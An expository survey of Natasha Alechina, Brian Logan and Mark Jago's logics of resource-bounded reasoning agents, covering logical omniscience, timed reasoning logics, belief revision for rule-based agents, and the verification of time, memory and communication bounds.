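# Natasha Alechina's logics of resource-bounded reasoning agents, with Brian Logan and Mark Jago

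## Logical omniscience and the case for treating beliefs as stored formulas

Logics of resource-bounded reasoning describe agents that need time to draw conclusions and have limited memory to store them. In this literature, an agent is a program (or a robot running one) that takes in information, forms beliefs and acts on them. Natasha Alechina, a logician, and Brian Logan, a computer scientist working on agent design and programming, published their first such logics in 2001. Mark Jago, a philosopher and logician, soon joined them. They challenged the standard logic of belief's assumption that an agent already believes everything that follows from what it believes.

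### Belief as truth in every possible world

The standard account goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). A model contains a set of possible worlds, an assignment of true or false to each basic proposition at each world, and an accessibility relation, which picks out the worlds the agent cannot rule out. The agent believes φ, written Bφ, exactly when φ is true at every accessible world.

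Logical omniscience follows from this definition and the truth tables. A tautology is true at every world, so the agent believes it, however long it is. If the agent believes φ and φ → ψ, both are true at each accessible world. By the truth table for →, ψ is true at each of those worlds too, so the agent also believes ψ. Repeating the argument shows that the agent believes the conclusion of any chain of deduction from its beliefs, without any effort. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven closure conditions that are called logical omniscience. The strongest, closure under logical entailment, implies the other six.

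Logical omniscience does not matter for some purposes. Halpern, Moses and Vardi point out in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that people who analyse distributed systems ascribe knowledge to the processes from outside, without supposing that a process computes what it "knows". Omniscience becomes a problem when an agent has to act on its beliefs.

In *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, Jago gives the example of a rule-based agent, which keeps facts in a working memory and adds new ones by firing if-then rules whose conditions match those facts. The agent is a shop's program with two rules: whoever spends over 1,000 is a premium customer, and premium customers get 10 per cent off any product. Its memory holds the facts that Jones has spent over 1,000 and that a laptop and a pair of sunglasses are products. The agent fires one rule per cycle. In the first cycle it can only conclude that Jones is a premium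 customer. In the second it derives one of the two discounts, and in the third the other.

Suppose this program must quote Jones a price for the laptop after two cycles. The discount follows logically from the rules and facts, so under possible-worlds semantics the program believes from the start that the discount applies. A designer who trusts that ascription will predict the reduced price, but the program will quote the full price if it used its second cycle on the sunglasses.

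### Earlier remedies

Logicians had known about the problem of logical omniscience for decades and had proposed several ways to fix it. Alechina and Logan (2010) discussed some of these in *Computationally Grounded Account of Belief and Awareness for AI Agents* before making their own proposal.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's logic of awareness gives each state a set of formulas of which the agent is aware. The agent explicitly believes φ when φ is true at all accessible worlds and belongs to that set, so it can miss a consequence by being unaware of it. But explicit belief still depends on an accessibility relation, which Alechina and Logan distrust most, for reasons given below. The logic also doesn't represent the time reasoning takes. The shop's program handles formulas about laptop discounts all day, so on any natural reading it is aware of this one, and the logic again gives it the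 belief at cycle zero. A modeller could keep the formula out of the awareness set until the program derives it, but then the set alone would determine when the program believes it.

Kurt Konolige's deduction model (1986) does not use possible worlds. An agent has a base set of formulas and a set of inference rules, and it believes whatever it can eventually derive from them. The model therefore describes what the agent would believe after unlimited deliberation with unlimited memory. As Jago notes, an agent with a complete set of rules still believes every consequence of its base set, so the model avoids omniscience only for agents with incomplete rules. Alechina and Logan keep Konolige's separation between the logic in which the agent reasons and the logic in which an observer reasons about the agent, but they accept the closure of beliefs under the agent's rules only in special circumstances.

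In algorithmic knowledge, proposed by Halpern and colleagues, an agent's local state contains an algorithm as well as data. The agent knows φ when the algorithm, given φ and the data, returns "Yes"; it can also return "No", or "?" when it cannot tell. Alechina and Logan object that the computation is instantaneous, since it takes place outside the transitions between the system's states. Halpern and colleagues agree that the algorithm finishes within one round whatever its complexity, but reply that a round can be as long as the modeller likes, and that a longer computation should be split among successive states. Their reply is reasonable, but they concede a lot by making it. Once the modeller has split the reasoning into single inferences, each state holds the formulas derived so far, and the algorithm only has to look up whether φ is among them.

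Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis had already split reasoning up in this way. In their step logic (1990), each round of inference takes one time step, so an agent that holds the premises at time *t* obtains the conclusion at *t* + 1. Alechina and Logan acknowledge that their own approach is similar. Jago describes two limits of step logic. The original version had no semantics, that is, no account of the models its formulas describe. Each state also had exactly one successor, so the logic could not distinguish what an agent *can* derive in two steps from what it *must* have derived by then, and Jones's price depends on that distinction.

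Alechina and Logan's first attempt was more conservative. "Logical Omniscience and the Cost of Deliberation" (2001) proposed two logics that allow for deliberation time but keep a more or less standard possible-worlds semantics, with classical worlds. Their 2002 paper, "Ascribing Beliefs to Resource Bounded Agents", is about what entitles an observer to say that a program in a given state believes something. Jamroga and Tabatabaei, in "Accumulative Knowledge Under Bounded Resources", describe the idea common to the two papers as delayed belief. The agent reasons perfectly in some decidable logic (one where an algorithm can always determine, in finite time, whether a conclusion follows), but it comes to believe the consequences of its beliefs only after a delay.

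Jamroga and Tabatabaei complain that delayed belief includes no quantity of resource, so nobody can ask what a larger budget would change. Ho Ngoc Duc, who built another logic of reasoning over time, explains in *Why explicit knowledge is not enough* that quantities matter because a qualitative notion of time can express that one agent always knows something before another does, but not that an agent can solve a problem within a given period.

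### Reading beliefs off the agent's memory

By 2010 Alechina and Logan had given up possible worlds as an account of belief. Their argument starts from verification, which means proving that a program behaves as it should. Many designers build agents on the belief-desire-intention model, in which beliefs and goals together determine which plans the agent adopts. An ordinary logic of programs could describe such an agent with one arbitrary variable for "the agent believes *p*" and another for "the agent has *p* as a goal". But this hides the link between the two, and makes it hard to express a general principle such as "no agent has as a goal what it already believes to be so". The logic therefore needs operators for belief and for goals, and each operator needs a defined meaning.

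Alechina and Logan require belief ascriptions to be computationally grounded, meaning that the contents of the agent's internal state must determine which beliefs an observer ascribes to it. Accessibility relations do not meet this requirement because programs do not contain them. To check a particular program against a possible-worlds logic, an engineer would have to extract the relation from the code, and there is no general method for doing so.

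Defenders of possible worlds reply that accessibility can be defined in terms of the program. In an interpreted system, two global states are indistinguishable to an agent when its own local state is the same in both, and local states are concrete. Alechina and Logan answer that this is a roundabout way of consulting the agent's memory, since a checker must inspect every global state in which that memory is the same. They also find that it ascribes far too much knowledge to the agent. Suppose the agent's present local state occurs in only one global state, and that state has a single successor, where *q* is true. Then "in the next state, *q*" holds at every state the agent cannot distinguish from the present one, so the agent "knows" that *q* will be true next, although nothing in its memory indicates this. One could defend the ascription as a measure of the information that the state carries,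 but it is useless for predicting what the agent will do.

Their alternative takes a global state *s* to consist of a local state for each agent plus a state of the environment. Each agent's local state consists of finitely many memory locations, each holding one of finitely many values. A fixed mapping A_i translates those values into a set of literals, which are basic propositions or their negations. The truth condition is then a lookup:

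*M*, *s* ⊨ B_i *p* if and only if *p* ∈ A_i(*s*)

Agent *i* believes *p* in state *s* of model *M* exactly when *p* is in the set of formulas that the mapping assigns to *i* in *s*. For example, a memory location might store the output of a temperature sensor as an integer between −50 and 50. If the value is 20, the mapping ascribes the belief that it is 20 °C outside. A coarser mapping could turn every value above 20 into the single belief that it is warm. The mapping does not depend on the real temperature, so false beliefs need no special treatment. An agent with two sensors may believe both *p* and not-*p*, and one whose sensor has failed may have no belief about the weather. The agent does not have to store anything that looks like a sentence, so the method also covers simple reactive programs.

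Alechina and Logan state that the proposal is technically equivalent to the existing syntactic account of belief, on which an agent believes the formulas in an arbitrary set attached to its state. They add a mapping from memory, which explains where the formulas come from. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, observe that anyone who uses a syntactic structure has to give such an explanation. Choosing the translation still requires some understanding of how the program uses the values. If the program treats its data as reports about the sensors and not about the weather, the two conflicting readings become two different propositions and the contradiction disappears.

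Lorini and Song (2022) later extended the idea to awareness in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*. Earlier logics had taken what an agent is aware of as given, whereas theirs computes it from the agent's belief base, a stored set of formulas.

The account also fits what people do when they verify real agent programs. Alechina and Logan cite a project that officially adopted a possible-worlds logic for programs in the language AgentSpeak(F) but in practice counted an agent as believing φ when φ was in its belief base. Their own example uses SimpleAPL, a small agent language whose programs draw no inferences. A cleaning robot starts in room 1 with a charged battery and the goal of cleaning two rooms, and each use of suction drains the battery. Automatic theorem provers proved that after three passes through its program, the robot will believe that both rooms are clean. It cleans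 the first room, moves to the second and recharges, then cleans there.

### When closure is safe

The cleaning robot never infers anything, so its beliefs are simply what it has stored. For agents that do infer, a modeller may still want to save effort by treating their beliefs as closed under inference. Alechina and Logan allow this for an agent that answers queries or chooses actions on the basis of its beliefs, provided two conditions hold:

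1. The closure is under the inferences that the agent's program really implements, so that it can derive every belief ascribed to it.
2. The model's unit of time is fairly coarse, and the agent's deduction finishes within a finite and reasonably short time.

A rule-based agent with finitely many facts and a fast, terminating procedure may qualify. The shop's program qualifies if an observer looks at it only every three cycles, but not if the observer looks every two. When the rules involve arithmetic, the procedure may never stop, and treating the agent's beliefs as closed then attributes to it conclusions it will never reach. A timeout fixes this. If the observer samples the agent every ten minutes, the agent's beliefs are those it can derive in that time.

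The safest policy is to assume no closure at all and to make every inference a visible change of state. This leads to a transition system, a set of states with arrows showing which state can follow which. In the shop example, one arrow leads from the initial state to the state where the agent has derived that Jones is a premium customer. There the path forks, with one branch adding the laptop discount and the other the sunglasses discount, and the branches meet again when the agent has derived both. Formulas about time can describe this system. For example, "on some path, the agent believes in the laptop discount after two steps" is true at the initial state. The formula becomes false if "some path" is changed to "every path", and true again if "two steps" is then changed to "three steps". Model checking automatically tests whether such a formula is true in a given transition system, so a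 machine can check a resource bound such as an upper limit on inference steps. Alechina, Logan and Jago went on to build logics of timed inference for rule-based agents, and later work with other colleagues added limits on memory and messages.

### Two objections

The most common complaint about syntactic belief is that it obeys no interesting laws, which is accurate as a description. Halpern and Pucella restate a theorem that, for any finite set of formulas, some syntactic structure contains a world where the agent knows exactly those formulas, so no principle about knowledge is valid beyond what propositional logic guarantees. The same theorem holds for awareness, algorithmic knowledge and the approach that admits logically impossible worlds. Those approaches make more principles valid only under further assumptions. For example, if an agent must consider at least one world possible, then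 under the awareness approach everything it knows must be jointly consistent. That law would exclude the agent with two disagreeing thermometers.

Jago extends the argument to defenders of possible worlds who add impossible ones. To remove every unwanted closure condition, they need worlds that obey no rule of inference. The formulas true at all such accessible worlds then form an arbitrary set, so one could have started with the set. A modeller who wants a law can impose it as a condition on the set. For example, requiring every formula in the set to be true restores the principle that whatever is known is true.

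Duc makes a stronger version of the complaint. In *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance* he warns that logics which merely weaken the agent end up describing "complete idiots", who cannot draw the most elementary inference. Adding back the "obvious" inferences does not help much, because nobody has found a sharp line between obvious and difficult ones, and a few rules that look weak can combine into a powerful system. Duc concludes that a logic should restrict how often an agent can apply its rules, rather than change the rules themselves. Transition systems do this, and it seems the right answer to the objection. Alechina and Logan want the belief operator to obey no laws of its own, since any regularities should come from the agent's architecture and program. Those regularities show up in how the agent's beliefs change. In the shop example, the agent ends with the same beliefs whichever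 discount its program derives first.

The other objection is that an agent could believe "*p* and *q*" without believing "*q* and *p*", because these are different strings. But Alechina and Logan ascribe only literals, and Jago allows only literals and rules, so none of the agents discussed here can believe a conjunction. An observer can still say that an agent believes *p* and believes *q*, but that conjunction belongs to the observer's language, which is classical, so the order makes no difference.

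This mostly settles the matter by keeping the agent's language small. A rule with conditions *p*, *q* and a rule with conditions *q*, *p* are still different formulas, and an agent can have one without the other, but this has little effect because both fire in the same circumstances and add the same fact. For an agent that does store conjunctions, whether believing "*p* and *q*" includes believing "*q* and *p*" depends on its program. If the program compares strings, an agent that has stored only "*p* and *q*" will fail to find "*q* and *p*" when asked, and a logic that ascribed the second belief to it would mispredict its reply. If the program ignores order when matching, closure under reordering meets the first of the two conditions above, and the modeller can assume it whenever the matching is quick enough to meet the second.

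## 2004 to 2008: timing and revising the beliefs of rule-based agents

In 2004 Alechina, Logan and Mark Whitsey published *A Complete and Decidable Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*, which introduced Timed Reasoning Logics (TRL). Every formula in these logics names an agent and a moment, so any statement about an agent's belief specifies when the agent holds it. Mark Whitsey is Mark Jago. A University of Nottingham publication list credits Jago with another 2004 TRL paper, which Jago cites under the name Whitsey.

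### Timed Reasoning Logics

A TRL formula has the form (*i*, *t*): φ and means that agent *i* has φ in its memory at time *t*. A model gives each agent a set of formulas for each time, and the labelled formula is true when φ belongs to the set for *i* at *t*. For a single agent with memory *m*(*t*) at time *t*, every model must satisfy this equation:

*m*(*t* + 1) = inf(*m*(*t*)) ∪ obs(*t* + 1)

The set obs(*t* + 1) contains whatever the agent observes at time *t* + 1. The function inf runs the agent's inference procedure once on its memory. Old formulas stay in memory only if inf returns them along with the new conclusions. One can model a different kind of agent by changing inf.

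In the version called TRL(STEP), the agent draws every inference it can at each time step, as in step logic. Modus ponens takes one step: from (*i*, *t*): φ and (*i*, *t*): φ → ψ, one may infer (*i*, *t* + 1): ψ. An agent that starts at time 0 with the beliefs *p*, *p* → *q* and *q* → *r* believes *q* at time 1 and *r* at time 2. One cannot derive (*i*, 1): *r*, although *r* follows classically from the agent's initial beliefs.

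Alechina, Logan and Whitsey proved TRL(STEP) sound and complete, so a labelled formula is derivable from others exactly when it is true in every model where they are true. They also proved it decidable, but their bound on the decision procedure's running time is a tower of exponentials of height *t*. A tower of four 2s is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. The procedure can therefore always answer the question in principle, but no one could rely on it for distant deadlines. The bound is for the worst case, and an engineer who knows the starting facts and observations of a simple rule-based agent can answer the question by simulating the agent for *t* ticks.

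John Grant, Sarit Kraus and Donald Perlis had already given step logic a model theory in 2000, using full first-order logic. Their language has the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", and is much more expressive than TRL's labelled formulas. But it inherits the undecidability of first-order logic. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every first-order formula, whether it is valid. As Jago notes, some of the models contain beliefs that the agent could not have derived from its earlier ones, so Grant, Kraus and Perlis had to single out the "knowledge supported" models. TRL excludes such beliefs because its update equation fixes exactly what the next memory contains.

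### One rule per cycle

Many real rule-based systems do not fire all their rules at once. CLIPS, a rule-based programming tool from NASA's Johnson Space Center, fires one rule instance at a time, using a conflict resolution strategy to choose when several match. TRL(CLIPS) builds such a strategy into inf.

In the 2004 example, the agent knows that Snoopy is a dalmatian and needs two rule firings to derive Dangerous(snoopy) from that fact. If nothing else happens, it reaches this conclusion at step 2. If it observes another dalmatian, Spot, at step 1, its strategy gives priority to the new fact, so the agent spends its next two cycles on Spot and derives Dangerous(snoopy) only at step 4.

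This makes the logic non-monotonic: an extra premise can invalidate a conclusion. Given only the facts about Snoopy, one can derive that the agent believes Dangerous(snoopy) at step 2. If we add the premise that the agent observes Spot at step 1, this no longer follows. The agent's own reasoning is still monotonic, since it never withdraws a belief and still reaches the conclusion eventually. Only the observer's predictions about timing are non-monotonic. The timing matters if the agent has to decide at step 3 whether to approach Snoopy.

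In their companion paper, *Modelling communicating agents in timed reasoning logics* (2004), Alechina, Logan and Whitsey prove completeness and decidability for TRL in general. They also analyse a system of two communicating agents with different conflict resolution strategies, and show that the choice of strategy affects what information an agent can take into account at a given moment.

### Jago's branching models

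TRL needs to know the strategy and, like the original step logic, allows each state only one successor. Jago removed this limitation in 2006 by letting the agent fire any rule that matches. A rule matches a state when the agent has the rule and all its conditions but not yet its conclusion. Jago's models are transition systems that obey four conditions:

- For each matching rule, some arrow leads to a state that has the same formulas plus the rule's conclusion.
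- A state with no matching rule has an arrow to a state with the same formulas, so there is always a next state.
- There are no other arrows.
- The agent's rules are the same in every state.

The formula ◇φ means that φ holds in some next state, and □φ that φ holds in all of them. Writing the symbol *k* times looks *k* steps ahead. If an agent's program guarantees that it will believe α within *k* steps of believing λ₁, …, λₘ, the logic can prove

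Bλ₁ ∧ … ∧ Bλₘ → □ᵏBα

and it can prove this only if the guarantee holds, since Jago's axioms are sound and complete for the models of any given program.

Most of the axioms describe a single rule firing. The axiom Bα → □Bα makes beliefs permanent. By another axiom, if the agent believes a rule and its conditions, it believes the conclusion in some next state (◇). The axiom ◇(Bα ∧ Bβ) → Bα ∨ Bβ stops the agent from gaining two beliefs at once, so the shop program from the previous section cannot derive both of Jones's discounts in one cycle. Two further axioms require that any new belief be the conclusion of a rule whose conditions the agent already believed, and that, when some rules match, every next state contain the conclusion of one of them.

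To answer the charge that syntactic logics have no interesting properties, Jago proved several. If two states contain the same formulas, they satisfy exactly the same formulas of the observer's language, even when they belong to different models. They are also bisimilar, which means that each can match the other's transitions indefinitely. An engineer who knows the contents of the agent's memory therefore knows everything the logic can express about its future reasoning, regardless of how the agent reached that state.

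Jago also proved belief convergence. If two runs of a program start from the same state and stop after the same number of steps, both can be continued until the agents believe the same things. In the proof, each run fires the rules that only the other has used. These rules remain available because firing a rule never deletes a condition. Jago points out that the order of firing would matter if rules could remove facts from memory, and leaves that case to later work.

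These theorems answer the charge with laws about how beliefs change, which is where Alechina and Logan would look for them.

The models also stay small enough to search. Suppose the rules have *n* different conclusions. Merging states that contain the same formulas leaves at most 2ⁿ states reachable from the start, because each depends only on which of those conclusions the agent has added. (Jago uses the bound *n*ⁿ, which is looser when *n* is greater than 2.) The shop program has three conclusions and needs only five states.

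An algorithm can therefore decide whether a given formula is satisfiable for a given program. For a fixed program, Jago proves that this problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. When the program is part of the input, the problem is in PSPACE, which means an algorithm can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the program and formula. Jago regards the second result as important in practice because programs are often much longer than the formulas engineers want to check, and programs grow from one version to the next.

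### Messages as transitions

*Modal logics for communicating rule-based agents* (Alechina, Jago and Logan, 2006) extended the branching approach to systems of several agents. In each transition, one agent either fires a rule or communicates. Jago describes the changes to the models as easy. Each agent gets its own set of formulas in every state, and the modeller adds plausible rules about who can tell what to whom. Alechina and colleagues proved the logic sound and complete. They intended it to be used to show that a system is correct and meets a time bound, such as a guaranteed response time for a service.

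Splitting the shop program in two shows how such a bound works. Suppose one agent knows what customers have spent and works out who is a premium customer, while another knows the products and works out discounts. The only permitted message passes on a customer's premium status. The customer agent needs one transition to conclude that Jones is a premium customer and another to report it. The discount agent can derive the laptop discount in the third transition, but it may derive the sunglasses discount first. The system can therefore have the laptop discount after three transitions and must have it after four, one more in each case than the undivided program needed. The shop can promise Jones a price after four transitions, whichever rule the discount agent applies first. Later work put separate limits on the number of messages and the size of each agent's memory.

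### The standard theory of belief revision

In all these logics an agent's beliefs only accumulate, even when they contradict each other. An agent that relies on sensors and other agents' reports also needs a way to give beliefs up. The standard theory of how a rational agent should do this is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It distinguishes expansion, which adds a belief, from contraction, which removes one, and from revision, which adds a belief while keeping the whole consistent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, contraction by a belief A should satisfy six basic postulates:

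- Closure: the remaining beliefs include all their own logical consequences.
- Inclusion: contraction adds no beliefs.
- Vacuity: if the agent did not believe A, nothing changes.
- Success: the agent no longer believes A, unless A is a logical truth.
- Recovery: if the agent adds A back, it regains every belief it lost.
- Equivalence: contracting by logically equivalent formulas gives the same result.

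AGM assumes logical omniscience, and its belief sets are usually infinite. Even with a finite list of beliefs, contraction and revision remain NP-hard under classical logic. Reason-maintenance systems, developed by Jon Doyle and David McAllester from the late 1970s, are much faster. They record which beliefs the program derived from which others, and use these records when a belief has to be removed. But it was unclear whether such systems were rational in the AGM sense, and Doyle thought that a practical approach would have to abandon logical closure.

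In *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction* (2005), Alechina, Jago and Logan kept closure and weakened the logic instead. Their agent believes only literals and if-then rules, and it reasons in a logic they call W, whose single inference rule derives the conclusion of an if-then rule from that rule and its conditions. Once the agent has fired its rules until nothing new appears, its beliefs are closed under W. If it stops sooner, they are still closed under W if one counts only the rules it has fired. This makes a resource-bounded agent "omniscient" in a logic weak enough for it to use, and the AGM postulates can then apply to it.

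### The contraction algorithm

The agent stores a justification for each inference, consisting of the conclusion and a list of the premises. An observation gets a justification with an empty list. To contract by A, the agent does three things:

1. It deletes every justification that has A as a premise.
2. For each justification of A, it contracts by the weakest premise, using this same procedure. If the list of premises is empty, it just deletes the justification.
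3. It deletes A.

Logan's 2012 slides, *Preference-Based Belief Revision for Rule-Based Agents*, give the example of an agent reasoning about where a wine comes from. The agent knows that Château Lafite comes from Pauillac, that Pauillac is part of Bordeaux, that Bordeaux is part of France and that Tasmania is part of Australia. It has a rule that a wine from a place also comes from any larger place containing it, and another that a wine from France does not come from Australia. The agent concludes that Lafite comes from Bordeaux, then that it comes from France, and then that it does not come from Australia. Another agent then reports that Lafite comes from Tasmania, and the first agent derives from this that it comes from Australia.

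Suppose the agent trusts its initial facts more than reports, and so decides to contract by "Lafite comes from Australia". No justification has this belief as a premise, so the agent has no justifications to delete first. The belief's one justification has two premises, the report about Tasmania and the fact that Tasmania is part of Australia. The report is the weaker premise, so the agent removes it, and then removes "Lafite comes from Australia". The agent keeps everything it believed before the report. If it had given up "Lafite does not come from Australia" instead, it would also have lost the belief that Lafite comes from France and at least one of the beliefs supporting that.

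When the agent gives up a belief, the procedure deletes the justifications that depend on it but keeps their conclusions. If the agent gave up the belief that Lafite comes from Bordeaux, it would still believe that the wine comes from France, with no recorded reason. AGM permits this because it requires changes to be as small as possible. Alechina and colleagues also describe a variant that removes beliefs left without a justification, with the same order of computational complexity.

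Contraction takes O(*kr* + *n*) steps, where *r* is the number of rules, *k* the largest number of premises in a rule and *n* the number of literals in memory. Each justification with *k* premises has *k* + 1 pointers to it, and the agent deletes each pointer at most once. When rules contain variables, as in the wine example, *r* is instead the number of rule instances that have fired. In that example, four instances have fired, with at most two premises each, and memory holds nine literals, so contraction takes at most 4 × 3 + 9 = 21 steps.

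### The loss of recovery

The 2005 contraction operation satisfies every basic AGM postulate except recovery. For example, an agent whose only rule is A → B may believe both A and B. To give up B, it must also give up A, or the rule would bring B back. If it later learns B again, it does not regain A, because it never had the conditional "if B then A". A classical AGM reasoner would regain A, because that conditional is among the infinitely many consequences of its original beliefs, and contraction leaves it in place.

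Losing recovery is a small loss, because it is the most debated of the postulates and there are good counterexamples to it. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. Later, they learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery requires that this restore their beliefs about the son and the daughter, which would be odd. Alechina and colleagues show that their agent can satisfy recovery by saving its memory before each contraction and restoring it if the next operation adds the same literal back. In the Cleopatra example, however, this would bring back the beliefs that the reader took from the novel.

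The equivalence postulate holds trivially, because a literal on its own has no consequences in W except itself, so two literals are equivalent only when they are identical. In 2009, a reviewer for the zbMATH database suggested a more natural version, in which a literal's consequences would include everything the agent's rules derive from it. The postulate would then fail unless one also changed how the agent chooses what to remove.

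### Preferences and the 2008 results

The algorithm needs a way to identify the weakest premise. Alechina and colleagues give each observation a numerical quality. A derivation has the quality of its least preferred premise, and a belief has the quality of its best justification. Computing these values for the whole memory takes O(*n* log *n* + *kr*) steps, so preferences add little computation.

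Alechina, Jago and Logan (2008), in *Preference-based belief revision for rule-based agents*, named the operation McAllester contraction. A belief A depends on a belief B if going repeatedly from a conclusion to its weakest premise leads from A to B. McAllester contraction by A removes A and every belief on which A depends. The paper's representation theorem states that these contractions are the only operations that satisfy the five surviving AGM postulates and two more, which are that contraction never removes a rule and that it removes only beliefs on which A depends.

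That last condition, as worded in the 2012 slides, seems too weak for the theorem. For example, an agent might have the rules B, C → A and C → A, believe all three literals, and prefer C to B. McAllester contraction by A removes A, B and C, since B and C are each the weakest premise of a justification for A. Removing only A and C would stop A from returning and satisfy all the listed postulates. The theorem needs the condition to require removing every belief on which A depends and forbid removing any others.

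The 2008 paper also proves that contraction removes a least-preferred set of beliefs. The "worth" of a set is the preference value of its most preferred member, and no other set whose removal would get rid of A has lower worth. Any such set must contain A itself, so the theorem guarantees only that the agent never loses a belief it prefers to A. It doesn't limit how many beliefs the agent loses, and in the example above the agent loses B needlessly. According to the slides, one can extend the algorithm so that the set it removes is also minimal, still in polynomial time.

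### Adding a belief that conflicts with the rest

To revise by a new belief A, a classical reasoner can contract by not-A and then add A, which is known as the Levi identity. This doesn't work for rule-based agents, as the wine example shows. Before the report arrives, the agent has no belief that Lafite does *not* come from Tasmania, so there is nothing to contract. Adding the report then produces a contradiction about Australia. A classical reasoner would have inferred "not from Tasmania" from "not from Australia", but W has no rule for doing so.

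The agent therefore adds the new belief first, runs its rules until nothing new appears, and then contracts by the less preferred member of each contradictory pair. The 2008 version also sets the order in which the agent handles the pairs. Revision takes polynomial time, and the paper proves a representation theorem for it too.

This form of revision breaks the AGM postulate that the agent must believe the new information after revising. In the wine example, the agent rejects the report about Tasmania. That seems right for an agent that receives reports of varying quality, and the postulate is controversial even among AGM theorists. A designer can keep the postulate by making the agent always prefer newer information to older, provided that no single literal leads to a contradiction under the agent's rules.

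### Why weak reasoning makes revision cheap

Beliefs are classically consistent if some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them, and the number of possible assignments doubles with each new proposition. In W, everything the agent can derive is the conclusion of one of its rules, so running the rules produces a short, finite list. The agent then only has to check whether its memory contains both a literal and its negation.

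However, this method misses some inconsistencies. Suppose the agent has the rules *p* → *q* and not-*p* → *q*, believes not-*q*, and has no belief about *p*. These beliefs cannot all be true, because *q* follows whether or not *p* holds. But neither rule matches, so the agent does not derive *q* or find a contradiction to repair. If it later learns *p*, it will derive *q* and revise its beliefs.

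## 2006 to 2011: verifying bounds on time, memory and communication

The logics of 2004 to 2006 could bound an agent's time but not its memory. In *Model-Checking Memory Requirements of Resource-Bounded Reasoners*, Albore, Alechina and colleagues (2006) studied how much memory a single reasoner needs to reach a conclusion. They treated the search for a proof as a planning problem, in which the states are the possible contents of memory, the actions are inferences, and the goal is to have the conclusion in memory. Their reasoner used memory to store facts and to backtrack during a deduction. They used an existing planner, MBP, to look for strong plans, which reach the goal however their uncertain steps turn out. Even for simple problems, the amount of memory needed was hard to guess and closely tied to the length of the proof.

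*Verifying space and time requirements for resource-bounded agents* (2007), which Alechina, Jago and Logan wrote with Bertoli, Ghidini and Serafini, introduced the term "effective reasoning capability" for what such a check measures. The term means an agent's ability to infer consequences of its knowledge base within a given limit on memory and time. This work still dealt with one reasoner at a time, so it did not model messages.

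### Measuring the three resources

Hoang Nga Nguyen and Abdur Rakib then joined Alechina and Logan to combine limits on time, memory and messages in one logic. In Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2008), *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents*, each agent has a small working memory and a knowledge base of premises that it can consult at any time. A configuration is the content of working memory at one step, and a proof is a sequence of configurations that starts with an empty one. The agent reaches the next configuration by reading a premise into memory or by inferring a new formula from those already there. Either operation may overwrite a formula.

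Time is the number of configurations in the sequence, and memory is the largest number of formulas the agent holds at once. When several agents work together, they act in lockstep, and an agent can also copy a formula from another's memory. Communication is the total number of formulas copied.

An agent that can join formulas with "and" and take them apart again could store everything it knows as one long conjunction, which would count as only one formula. Alechina and colleagues therefore apply the formula-counting measure only to agents whose rules don't allow this.

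An example in Rakib (2011), *Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents*, shows that how much memory an agent needs depends on how its knowledge is written down. An agent with the premises A, A → B, B → C and C → D can reach D with two memory cells, because it can discard each fact once it has used it. If the last two premises are replaced with A ∧ B → C and B ∧ C → D, the agent needs three cells, because it has to keep B while it derives C. The two sets of premises are logically equivalent, since each makes all four letters true.

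To show how an agent can trade memory for time, Alechina and colleagues use one with two rules, modus ponens and conjunction introduction (which joins two formulas with "and"). Its premises are A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄, A₁ ∧ A₂ → B₁, A₃ ∧ A₄ → B₂ and B₁ ∧ B₂ → C₁, and it has to prove A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ C₁. They give a 17-step proof that uses three memory cells. The agent derives A₁ ∧ A₂, uses it to derive B₁, then overwrites it to make room for deriving B₂, and must derive it again at the end. With a fourth cell, the agent can keep A₁ ∧ A₂, which shortens the proof by three steps.

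The example doesn't quite work, because the agent can save the same three steps by changing the order. If it derives B₂ first and A₁ ∧ A₂ afterwards, it can keep A₁ ∧ A₂ to the end and never needs more than three cells. The trade-off is real if the goal also includes A₃ ∧ A₄. The proof then takes 15 steps with four cells and 18 with three. If the agent has three cells and derives B₂ before B₁, the cells must hold B₂, A₁ ∧ A₂ and the rule A₁ ∧ A₂ → B₁ when it derives B₁. It has then lost A₃ ∧ A₄ and must derive it again.

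### The logic BMCL

The agents in the main examples reason by resolution. Their formulas are clauses, which are literals joined by "or". When one clause contains a literal and another contains its negation, the agent can drop that pair and join what is left. From A₁ ∨ A₂ and ¬A₁ ∨ A₂, for instance, it gets A₂. Resolving A₂ with ¬A₂ leaves the empty clause ∅, which is a contradiction, so an agent that derives ∅ has shown that its premises are inconsistent.

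The logic for describing these agents, BMCL (bounded memory and communication logic), has two belief operators. Bʳ_i α means that agent *i* has read the clause α from its knowledge base or derived it, and Bᶜ_i α means that it has copied α from another agent. Agent *i* believes α, written B_i α, when either is true. As in the earlier logics, both operators are lookups in the agent's memory.

The two operators make it possible to recognise a message. Agent *i* copies α when another agent has α, *i* does not, and in the next state *i* has α as a copied clause. BMCL also has operators for the past, so formulas can be used to count the clauses an agent has copied so far.

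In every transition, each agent performs one action:

- Read puts a premise from the agent's knowledge base into its memory.
- Resolve adds the result of resolving two clauses in memory.
- Copy adds a clause from another agent's memory, provided the agent has not used up its allowance of messages.
- Null leaves the memory as it is.

The first three may overwrite a clause, and must do so if the memory is full. (A fifth action, Erase, is there only to simplify the axioms.)

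The limits on memory and messages are themselves axioms. For an agent with two memory cells, the memory axiom is

B_i α₁ ∧ B_i α₂ → ¬B_i α₃

for any three different clauses. An agent with *n* cells gets the corresponding axiom with *n* clauses on the left. The message axiom states that agent *i* has copied at most *n_C*(*i*) clauses, where *n_C*(*i*) is its allowance. Other axioms describe what an agent can add to its memory next, and what must already have been true if it has just added something.

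Each system of agents therefore has its own version of the logic, and giving an agent one more memory cell changes the axioms. (Later logics write the limits into the formulas instead.) Alechina and colleagues prove that each version is sound and weakly complete. The completeness is weak because it covers single formulas but not what follows from infinite sets of them.

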